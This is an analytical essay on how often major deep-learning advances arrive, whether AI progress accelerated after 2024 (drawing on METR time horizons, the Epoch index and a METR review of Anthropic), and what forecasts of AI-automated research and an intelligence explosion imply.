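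The transformer fits Sutton's argument well. It assumes less about word order than an LSTM does, and its advantage grows with compute. Sutton did not claim that methods are unimportant, and he recommended looking for advances much like this one, which depend on scale.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same year in *A Better Lesson* that people were still building in knowledge, but now through the design of the networks and the preparation of the data. For instance, people gave image-recognition networks a structure that lets them recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture.

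Patel and Han's result supports Brooks's argument about data, because people decided which web pages to keep, though trained classifiers do much of the selection for the newest collections. AlphaFold 2 supports his argument about design, because geometry is built into the model. Sutton's lesson is a better guide to which methods last than to which will produce the next advance.

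## How often do major advances arrive?

The eight advances arrived about once a year, judging by the dates of their papers. Dating them by the underlying idea or by the first major use changes the rate, and counting only those that changed the whole field lowers it sharply.

### Three dates for each advance

Several of the ideas are decades old. Jacobs and colleagues trained a router together with several experts in 1991. In 1993 Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs used small training sets to predict how well a classifier would do with more data. Göbel and colleagues used paired mutations in 1994 to predict which parts of a protein touch.

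| Advance | Idea first stated | Credited paper | First use in a leading system | Delays in years | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | 1991 | 2017 | 2024, DeepSeek-V3 | 26, then 7 | Hardware, then scale |
| Human feedback | 2011, agents trained on ranked behavior | 2017 | 2022, InstructGPT | 6, then 5 | Scale, then a product |
| BERT | 2015, pretraining on text before fine-tuning | 2018 | 2019, Google Search | 3, then 1 | Hardware |
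| Scaling laws | 1993 | 2020 | 2020, GPT-3 | 27, then 0 | Scale |
| LoRA | 2018, training in a few random directions | 2021 | 2021, GPT-3 | 3, then 0 | Scale |
| AlphaFold 2 | 1994 | 2021 | 2020, the CASP14 contest | 27, then −1 | Data |
| Chain of thought | 2017, written solutions before answers | 2022 | 2024, OpenAI's o1 | 5, then 2 | Scale, then automatic checks |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 2024, latent attention in V2 | 2024 | 2024, V3 itself | 0 | A shortage of fast chips |

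The advances took an average of 14 years to go from idea to use, with a median of 9 years. Most of that time passed before the credited paper appeared, and the median wait after it was about half a year.

The most common reason for these waits was that models were still too small. LoRA reduces the memory needed to fine-tune very large models, which few people had reason to do before GPT-3, and prompting models to write out their reasoning steps made the smallest ones less accurate. Training with human feedback worked on simulated robots in 2017, but InstructGPT also needed a capable language model to start from, and OpenAI's customers supplied many of its prompts. AlphaFold 2 needed the protein structures that experimenters had collected over decades.

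Other starting points are defensible. Counting from 1953, when psychologists used fill-in-the-blank tests to study reading, would lengthen BERT's first delay from 3 years to 65. *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an Edge essay on older AI advances, traces IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, to a variant of mixture-of-experts. If that is right, a leading system used the method six years before the paper that usually gets the credit.

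The apparent trend also depends on how each advance is dated. If the advances are dated by paper, four fall in 2017 to 2020 and four in 2021 to 2024, which looks steady. Dating them by first use changes the split to three and five, which looks like acceleration. Only three of the eight ideas were first stated in 2017 or later.

### How lists of breakthroughs mislead

People judge in hindsight which advances were major. A list from the summer of 2019 might well have included XLNet, whose lead over BERT shrank or vanished once RoBERTa improved BERT's training. A list from 2017 might have left out learning from human feedback, which researchers had by then used to train a simulated robot to do backflips.

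Fame also distorts the dates assigned to advances. The AI researcher Jack Morris counts four breakthroughs in a 2025 essay, reprinted by Freethink as *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He credits one of them, RLHF, to the InstructGPT paper of 2022. Christiano and colleagues had published the method five years earlier, but InstructGPT led to ChatGPT. Datasets seldom appear on such lists, and Edge notes that attention, funding and promotions have gone mostly to people who invent algorithms.

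Failures are harder to count because researchers rarely publish them. *Position* (2024), which urges researchers to publish negative results, reports that the number of AI publications more than doubled between 2010 and 2021, to almost 500,000. It argues that groups waste effort on the same problems and compares the field to a reinforcement learning algorithm that never receives negative feedback. Without data on failures, we can count successes per year but not per attempt, so we can't tell from the record how much work the next advance will take.

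Companies also keep some work secret, which makes the count of recent advances too low and their recorded dates too late. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's architecture, so the first leading language model with mixture-of-experts layers may be older than the table suggests.

Even careful studies tend to focus on areas where progress is easy to see. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) points out that one widely quoted conclusion about algorithms was based only on linear solvers, which may not be typical.

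### What three events can tell us

A simple calculation illustrates how little so short a record reveals. Suppose that only three of the eight advances changed the whole field, say human feedback, scaling laws and chain of thought. Three events in eight years make a rate of 0.375 a year. If such events arrive at random at a constant average rate, they follow a Poisson model, and the chance of at least one in the next t years is

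1 − e^(−rate × t)

For five years this gives 1 − e^(−1.875), or 85 percent.

But a much lower or higher rate could also have produced three events. At 0.08 a year, the chance of three or more in eight years is 2.5 percent, and at 1.1 a year, the chance of three or fewer is the same. These rates are the ends of the 95 percent interval, so the chance of another field-changing advance within five years could be anywhere from 32 percent to over 99 percent. The estimate depends about as much on which advances count as field-changing. Counting all eight gives a central estimate of 99 percent, while counting only one gives 46 percent.

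The interval reflects only chance variation in the count and is valid only if the model's assumptions hold. The model assumes that the eight years are a fair sample, but people study this period because so much happened in it. It also assumes that the events are independent, but earlier advances made possible R1, which combined reinforcement learning on written reasoning with a mixture-of-experts model. Finally, it treats all events as equal, although Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains they counted to two changes.

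The constant rate is also doubtful, since computing power and the number of researchers grew enormously. The rate could still have been roughly constant if ideas became harder to find as fast as both grew.

Long waits are also very unlikely under the Poisson model. At 0.375 events a year, the chance of waiting more than 20 years is about 1 in 1,800. A Pareto-type distribution, which allows more extreme values, can raise that chance to 1 in 72 with the same average wait. Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts describes a model of economic history whose predicted waits grow much longer when a Pareto distribution replaces the Poisson model's exponential one. Three events are too few to show which distribution is right.

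### Counting insights

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organization, tried to forecast AI from a much longer list of the insights behind current AI, which reached back to Han dynasty China. According to Epoch AI, the forecasting model used discoveries that the group judged at least as significant as the LSTM, and fitted a straight line to their running total since 1945. The user then guesses what fraction of the necessary insights researchers have already found.

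The result depends mostly on that guess. Suppose researchers made 100 such discoveries at an even pace between 1945 and 2018. If those are 80 percent of the total, the remaining 25 will take 18 years at the same pace. If they are half, the remaining 100 will take 73 years, and if they are a tenth, the remaining 900 will take 657. The list doesn't help choose among these fractions. Across five forecasting models, Epoch AI's staff collectively gave this one only 3 percent of the weight. Their review notes that assuming an even pace could be too optimistic if researchers found the easy insights first, or too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery.

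*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) measured performance rather than counting ideas. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, Go programs had gained about one rank a year for three decades, and the largest number anyone had factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades. Gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as those from better hardware. Progress varied from year to year but was fairly smooth over periods of a few years, with few large jumps.

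Smooth averages can hide uneven progress on individual problems. On the logic puzzles Grace examined, programs sometimes took almost as long as those from two years earlier and sometimes took a tiny fraction of the time. Selection also inflates apparent progress. In her data, programs improved much faster on problems that researchers picked after the fact than on those used in planned competitions.

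In 2013, Grace found steeply diminishing gains in accuracy in machine learning, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis told a correspondent that many language tasks had reached a plateau. One of his colleagues considered a gain of 2 BLEU points in translation very hard to achieve. Four years later, the transformer beat the English–German record by 2 points. The plateau under existing methods was therefore poor evidence of what the next method could achieve.

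Computer vision had already improved sharply in 2012, when the network later known as AlexNet had an error rate of about 15 percent in a contest where other entrants got 25 percent. Yann LeCun, who had developed that type of network decades earlier, told the same correspondent that the winners had used his old method with a very fast GPU program, a large dataset and eight months of tuning. Counting only new ideas would miss this advance, even though it changed the field.

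### New data as the source of leaps

AlexNet is also the first of Morris's four breakthroughs. In the Freethink essay he argues that the underlying methods mostly existed by the 1990s, and that each leap came when researchers learned to use a new source of data:

| Breakthrough | Date Morris gives | New source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks | 2012 | ImageNet, a large set of labeled images |
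| Transformers and language models | 2017 | Text from the web |
| RLHF | 2022 | Human judgments of text |
| Reasoning models | 2024 | Automatic checks, such as calculators and compilers |

He expects the next leap to come from another source, perhaps video or robots. To show that the choice of network matters less, he cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different architecture until it matched a BERT-like transformer trained on the same data.

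jbetker (2023), in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, had reported a similar impression after training many generative models at OpenAI. However he changed the settings, the models came to approximate their training data in great detail.

Edge supports the idea with six advances from 1994 to 2015, in which the key algorithm was on average about 18 years old and the key dataset less than three. This sixfold difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the essay dates algorithms by their first version and some datasets by their latest. For example, it counts the Wikipedia text that Watson used as one year old because it had been updated the year before, though Wikipedia had existed since 2001. A dataset built for a task will also tend to be recent when the task is solved.

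Morris's essay drew hundreds of comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in the thread *There are no new ideas in AI, only new datasets* (bilsbie, 2025). One commenter objected to describing training as memorization, arguing that a model turns its data into rules of thumb that sometimes solve a problem in a new way.

A stronger objection is that LSTMs fell further behind transformers as compute grew, even when Gundlach and colleagues trained both on comparable text. Without the transformer, web text would probably have been much less useful with the compute available at the time. AlphaFold 2's competitors also had access to the public protein archives, yet they did much worse.

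Only some of the eight advances fit the pattern. Human feedback and R1's automatic checks opened up new sources of training signal. BERT made better use of ordinary text, while mixture-of-experts, LoRA and most of V3's engineering made models cheaper without any new source. Morris himself credits research with making models cheaper. His account best explains new abilities, though even those required a method that could exploit the data.

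### More researchers for each advance

If advances keep arriving at a steady rate, more and more people may be working to produce each one. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), four economists report that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

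where the effective number is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. The working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) applies this to the whole US economy. Since the 1930s research effort has risen 23-fold while the growth rate has fallen by almost half, so productivity has fallen 41-fold.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives two likely reasons. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and when more of them work at once, they duplicate more of each other's work. The paper assumes that progress rises with the number of researchers to the power 0.75. On that assumption, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, and a tenfold speedup takes about 22 times as many researchers, even before ideas get harder to find.

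Critics question whether progress should be measured by percentage growth. If a crop yield rises by 1.5 units every year, growth is 1.5 percent at a yield of 100 but only 1 percent at 150. An essay published by the OECD explains that Bloom and colleagues would see falling productivity here, while others would see constant progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes the same objection about chips. After 25 doublings, the next one adds tens of millions of times as much density as the first did, so it's hardly surprising that it takes more people.

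The evidence for machine learning is thinner. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find*, a forum post, finds that teams and citation lists in AI papers grew between 1983 and 2023, but changes in publishing customs could explain the growth. Paper counts are no better as evidence of progress. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a finding that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers, while the range of topics studied shrinks by almost 5 percent.

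*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives more direct figures. Training efficiency has grown about threefold a year by one estimate, and staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If the rate of progress is constant while staff doubles every year, research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it halves every year, a far steeper fall than the 6.8 percent a year they found for chips.

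The paper compares growth in efficiency with growth in research effort, which gives a more favorable result. If staff were the only input and grew 2.5-fold a year while efficiency grew 3-fold, each doubling of staff would go with ln 3 / ln 2.5 = 1.2 doublings of efficiency. With lower estimates of efficiency growth, 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier, this ratio falls to 0.4 and 1.0, respectively. A full calculation also has to include the computing power researchers use for experiments.

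*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that such estimates come from years in which computing budgets for training grew rapidly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on the larger budgets. If so, each researcher contributed less than these ratios imply.

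## Has progress sped up since 2024?

Two public measures suggest that models began improving faster around 2024, as one might expect given how quickly staff at frontier developers have grown. A second acceleration seems to have begun inside Anthropic in late 2025, but most of the evidence for it isn't public.

### One score from many benchmarks

A benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore links easy and hard benchmarks through the models that have taken both. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and chooses them so that the actual scores come close to

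expected score = sigmoid(slope · (capability − difficulty))

For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 140 should score 50 percent, one at 150 should score 73 percent and one at 160 should score 88 percent.

According to Epoch AI, the best score began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024 and has gained roughly 14 to 15 points a year since then, which implies about 8 points a year before. Release schedules can distort this comparison, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. In a broader test for acceleration, Epoch AI drew straight lines between successive records to remove this effect. It reports that its main conclusions hold however it treats the data.

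The size of a point on the index is arbitrary, so 15 points a year means little by itself. The second measure uses a more familiar unit.

### Task length in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the average time of those who succeed.
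2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

Suppose the fitted curve for a task of t minutes is

P(success) = sigmoid(0.6 · log₂(120 / t))

The agent's 50 percent horizon is two hours. It has a 65 percent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35 percent chance of completing a four-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is 24 minutes.

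A horizon describes how difficult a task is rather than how long an agent works on it, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also averages very uneven results. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and never solved another third.

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its estimates in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, which means a doubling every 3.6 months. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons for several leading models, from which one can calculate how fast they doubled:

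| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

The last value is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If the true horizon was 5 hours, horizons would still have doubled every 4.8 months after o1, so the acceleration since 2024 would remain. But the doubling time between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 8 months. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artifact.

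The two measures agree fairly well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. By that rule, if the index rises 8 points a year, the horizon doubles every seven and a half months, and if it rises 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months.

### When models outran the tasks

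To measure a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But 31 was too few by May, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This strengthens the case for an acceleration, because models took 21 months to get through most of the easier range, from GPT-4 to o1, and then progressed faster through the harder one.

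METR's November 20 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

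### Tests and real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers, because software scores every task, no task involves other people or agents, and mistakes rarely have consequences. He also considers METR's sample of human testers too small and biased. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and says its task times are closer to what a new hire would need than to what someone who knows the project would need.

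Because of these faults, a 12-hour horizon is not equivalent to a day and a half of an employee's work. The faults matter less for judging whether progress has sped up, unless the gap between tests and real work is growing.

Naam estimates AI systems' time horizons from figures that OpenAI and Google published on how often their staff's requests to these systems succeed. At an 80 percent success rate, he finds a horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's trend are 41 and 33 times as long. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

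Part of the difference comes from whose time is measured. An expert may need only a tenth of the time METR's testers need, which would leave a three- to fourfold gap. The slow growth is harder to dismiss, though researchers may give harder tasks to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam's figures suggest that the acceleration is smaller in everyday research than on tests, but they cover only a few months and can't show whether everyday research sped up in 2024.

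### Reasoning training and the acceleration of 2024

Reasoning models are an obvious candidate for the cause of the 2024 acceleration. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 five months after Epoch AI's estimated turning point. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl credit reasoning models with large gains in 2025 on problems whose answers are easy to check. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 10 to 25 percent between January and October. These gains came largely without bigger training runs.

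If reasoning training caused the acceleration, part of it could be temporary. A developer that spends 1 percent of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold and raise the total by only 9 percent. Once reinforcement learning takes half of the compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Growth in the Epoch index had not slowed by September 2026.

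### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The evidence for a further acceleration comes from a report that METR published on November 5, 2026, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had invited METR to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between August 12 and October 29, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

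METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said the factor could be closer to 1.3 or 3.

This result depends partly on models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz explains that, from the released models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. Further gains at the same high pace, however, mean that the rate itself has increased. The documentation for Anthropic's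 Haiku 5.5 gave a factor of 1.7, and the newer internal models raised it to 1.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic did use more compute, but if compute grows by the same factor every year, it adds about the same number of points every year and can't make the line steeper. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

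### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. If Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the added 1, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. On this reading, AI multiplies Anthropic's pace by about 1.7 and accounts for 40 percent of its current progress.

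This helps explain a disagreement over whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached this point, and Mowshowitz reports that in its September documentation for Opus 5.5, the company estimated a speedup of at least 1.5-fold. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. A factor of 1.7 is just below the required 2, but if progress has tripled and AI's share is still 80 percent, the factor is 2.1. METR also reviewed the August risk report and found that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

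Employees who used the best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, and in May METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic for relying on a similar survey. Even if that figure were accurate, the company wouldn't work 12 times as fast. If half of a project consists of waiting for experiments to run, making the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast.

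### Reasons for doubt

Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and that revealing them could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was contributing.

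METR says its estimate could be too high because AECI measures tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. If a normal pace would have been 1.3 times Anthropic's pace in those years, a factor of 1.9 falls to 1.5. The estimate could also be too low, because AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, according to a German translation of the report on uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

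The study also covers only one company. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record to catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule this out, because Anthropic could have spent more on staff, data or experiments.

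Industry totals can mislead in a similar way. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd shows that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased, without either company having to grow faster.

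### Is there a new advance behind it?

Pachocki credited OpenAI's 2026 gains in pretraining mostly to research and compute rather than to AI systems. This doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's account of Anthropic, because he was explaining the whole gain, while METR's 80 percent applies only to the acceleration. If AI accounts for about 40 percent of Anthropic's current progress, humans and computing power still account for most of the progress at both companies.

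Neither company has named a method comparable to reasoning training. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses index scores to estimate that the time horizon rose by almost three doublings in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. That would put Mythos Preview's horizon at 87 hours, far longer than METR can measure. Anthropic attributed the gains to human research and withheld the details.

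The public record is therefore consistent with many small improvements, which AI assistants now help researchers find and test faster, but also with one or two large advances that remain secret. McCandlish's worry about giving rivals a road map suggests that at least some of what Anthropic found is specific enough to copy.

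## What can the record tell us about future progress?

People draw four main conclusions from the history of deep learning. Some expect the trends to continue, and others expect them to slow as computing power grows more slowly. A third group thinks further progress requires a fundamentally new idea, and a fourth expects AI systems to find the next advances themselves. These views partly overlap, and the evidence so far doesn't rule out any of them.

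### Extending the trends

Individual advances arrived irregularly, but broad measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index rose steadily for years at a time. Forecasters can extend such a trend without knowing which method comes next, as long as new methods keep replacing those that stop producing gains. OpenAI seems to have made such a switch when it turned to reasoning training while its pretraining loss hardly changed.

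Simple extrapolation can give early dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods tried by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One extends the trend in AI's research taste, which is roughly the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments. Even if progress doesn't accelerate any further, this trend reaches the level of the best human researchers by about the end of 2027.

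Naam objects that these trends come from tests, while real research is messier. By his estimate, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* overstates the length of real tasks that AI can now complete by more than 100 times. If that gap stayed constant, it would equal about seven doublings, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, and if so, the trend on tests is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do a researcher's job.

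### If compute grows more slowly

The trends were steady partly because computing budgets grew steadily. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in compute, rather than the passing of time, may explain most of the apparent progress in methods, because the largest gains from new methods depended on scale. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate it would grow almost 1,200-fold in five more years. If developers can't pay for that much compute, their methods will also seem to improve more slowly. The philosopher Toby Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027.

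Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses Gundlach and colleagues' projections to compare gains in training efficiency with and without growth in compute. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain came from the transformer, so efficiency would rise even more slowly in years without a comparable advance.

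However, Forethought, a research organization, points out that scale dependence could also be a reason to expect faster progress. If each level of compute makes different methods worthwhile, past gains are a poor guide to what researchers will find at higher levels. The figures cover only pretraining loss. Forethought suspects that the benefits of reasoning training depend on scale too, but nobody has measured how. Models have also improved for a year at a time without much growth in training compute.

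### Is a fundamental idea missing?

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said in late 2024 that "pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end" (quoted in Understanding AI, *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*). He has since said the field is in an era of research. Yann LeCun goes further and argues that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence.

One argument for this view is that AI will probably need new paradigms to improve its sample efficiency (how much it learns from each example), as the news site Transformer suggests in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. In mathematics and programming, developers can get around the problem by having a model write many problems and solutions, using a program to keep those that pass a check, and training the next model on them. Games are even easier, and AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours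 by playing against itself. But nobody can simulate a clinical trial or a year of running a company that quickly and accurately.

The weakness of this argument is that people can decide afterwards whether a change was fundamental. Reasoning models, for example, combined two existing techniques, reinforcement learning and written intermediate steps, and solved problems that earlier models could not. Even if AI does need another such change, the rough count of past field-changing advances suggests that one is likely within five years, though far from certain.

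### AI systems as researchers

Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He bases this on the sudden success of OpenAI's models on open mathematical problems. Deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but he notes that its researchers have often missed simple insights for years.

Some of the history supports him. Developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size for two years before Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it, and more careful experiments could have revealed the mistake sooner. But most of the eight advances required larger models, better hardware or more data, and cleverer researchers could not have made these available much sooner.

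OpenAI's Boaz Barak describes the feedback loop in a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Clever ideas lower the loss, which means a better model, and better models are better at finding clever ideas. There are early signs of this. Pachocki says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Neither example shows that AI can find an advance as important as the transformer.

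The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that models already do well, because both reward extreme persistence in trying easy ideas. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* contrasts his view with that of Garicano and Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find.

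Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that running more copies of a model doesn't solve this, because they finish more problems in less time but add little on the hardest ones. The compute needed for experiments is another obstacle. Josephson and his colleagues found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use the same chips.

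It is also unclear whether the loop has started. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's thread on LessWrong, suggests that Anthropic may instead have started large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. Each company sped up once, with OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubling in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubling in late 2025.

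### Davidson's calculation

The second and fourth views conflict most directly over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. In many models, this depends on the ratio

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If AI did all the research, doubling its efficiency would let the same chips do twice as much research. In a simple model, progress would then accelerate if the parameter r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the one before, and with r = 0.8 it takes 19 percent more. If staff are the only input, published growth rates for efficiency and staff imply values of r between 0.4 and 1.2, a range that includes both acceleration and slowdown.

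In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asks whether such estimates are too high. The usual measure of efficiency includes the extra gain that scale-dependent methods bring as training budgets grow. Those budgets would stay roughly constant during a software intelligence explosion, so that gain would be missing.

He illustrates the difference with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and with three times as many in 2026:

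| | Usual measurement | At constant compute |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used with 2026 methods | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| Operations needed for the same performance with 2025 methods | 10 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Gain | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The right gain for estimating r is 2.5. Davidson thinks the correction is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months. If compute triples in a year, it grows only about 1.3-fold in a quarter, so a new method has little time to benefit from scale before it becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison. Comparing methods many years apart gives a much larger error. In another of his invented examples, mixture-of-experts layers give a gain of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵.

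Even a small correction matters if r is close to 1. Growth rates depend on the logarithm of the gain, so replacing 3.3 with 2.5 lowers r by about a quarter, for example from 1.2 to 0.9. The reduction would be smaller if companies measured quarterly, but Davidson is guessing how often they measure. The correction also affects only how we measure methods that people have already found. If researchers need ever larger experiments to find new ones, as Josephson's results suggest, progress at constant compute could be slower than the corrected figure implies.

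### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasts of advanced AI differ partly because forecasters are predicting different things. Lifland and colleagues forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects more limited automation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel that included superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, forecast a much broader milestone, AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

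| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lambert | October 2026 | Automated research on architecture and data for the current kind of model | In 2 to 3 years | – |
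| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | June 2026 | Better than top professionals in non-physical jobs | Median 2050 | Arrival before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | June 2026 | Same | Median 2047 | Arrival before 2100 |

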